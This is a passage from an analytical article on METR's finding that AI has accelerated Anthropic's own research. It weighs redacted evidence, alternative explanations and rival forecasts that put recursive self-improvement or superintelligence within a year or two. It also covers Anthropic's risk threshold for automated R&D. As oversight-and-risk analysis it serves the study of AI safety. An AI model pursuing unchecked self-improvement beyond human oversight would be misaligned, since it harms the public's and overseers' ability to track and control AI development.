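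If Anthropic's researchers started using each model soon after its training ended, the generation time in mid-2026 was only a month or two. But Model 3 was probably well under way when Model 2 was ready, so Model 2 could have helped only with the last part of the work. Anthropic has since moved the start of its next pretraining run to January, so the next new base model will take longer.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

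METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more computation, but it was already doing so before October 2025, when progress was slower. Computation would have had to start growing faster to explain the acceleration.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez reports that METR did not think a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could explain why the acceleration had lasted so long, though any of them could have started it. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of today's acceleration, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI help.

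The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI having contributed to it. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter of it that way, under human supervision. One researcher told METR that people had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked. AI still helps mostly by assisting people, and METR saw only early signs of larger contributions from AI working alone.

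Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its team did not fully agree on how to interpret the evidence.

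Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is plausible if the speed-up comes mainly from a method that rivals could copy. It also means that the companies best able to measure self-improvement may be the least willing to publish what they find.

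METR's estimate could be too high for other reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and these are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. For example, growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has started solving famous open problems.

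METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the limits changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The published list does not include training time, so long rollouts or safety reviews could still set a minimum time between models, even if METR is right about the four it lists.

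### The case for a smaller speed-up

Toby Ord, who analysed the effect of minimum cycle lengths, gets an acceleration of only about 1.4 from the same test scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and his estimate allows for that jump.

Anthropic's scores for individual models give this some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend of about 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the trend. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

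The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR's main evidence is unpublished, and that the test scores are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also had the company's figures for training computation. This is a reason to give METR's judgement more weight than an outsider's reading of the chart, but outsiders cannot confirm that the unpublished evidence is as strong as METR thinks.

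A second objection is that AI coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index across all companies started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Growth in Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, so each company sped up once, by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

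This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's acceleration has lasted is weaker evidence that AI is helping than it first appears. METR partly agrees about how the acceleration began, since it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has sustained the acceleration since then, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

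Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller in comparison with its rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. The company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced it was right.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to practical work. At OpenAI, the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than in the AI 2027 scenario or METR's earlier trends. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work, so this slower growth doesn't directly contradict METR's finding. But it is a good reason not to assume that research in general has sped up as much as test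 scores.

### The case for alarm

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees METR's finding as confirmation of what the companies had been saying. In AI 2027, research reaches this speed in early 2027, so events are a few months ahead of the scenario. A simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automation, gets AI leading the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year.

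The findings led some researchers to change their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected an acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, said they made superintelligence within one or two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year.

These forecasts depend on the rate continuing to rise beyond twice its old level. If AI help is the main cause of the speedup, better models should raise the rate further, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. If nostalgebraist is right, the rate should settle near its new level, as OpenAI's did. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. Another year of scores would be much better evidence than the current chart.

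### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps the company make two years of normal progress in one. In its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, the company estimated that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

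On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It has also admitted that it recognised a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened. Because test scores reflect research the company has already finished, relying on forecasts is sensible, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

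McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A week later, Zinner had found no separate announcement about the threshold, and Anthropic was still promising further reports.

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has shown how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. If several companies published it regularly, outsiders could compare how fast their pretraining was improving without waiting for launches. They would still need the start and end dates of each run to tell whether models were taking less time to make.
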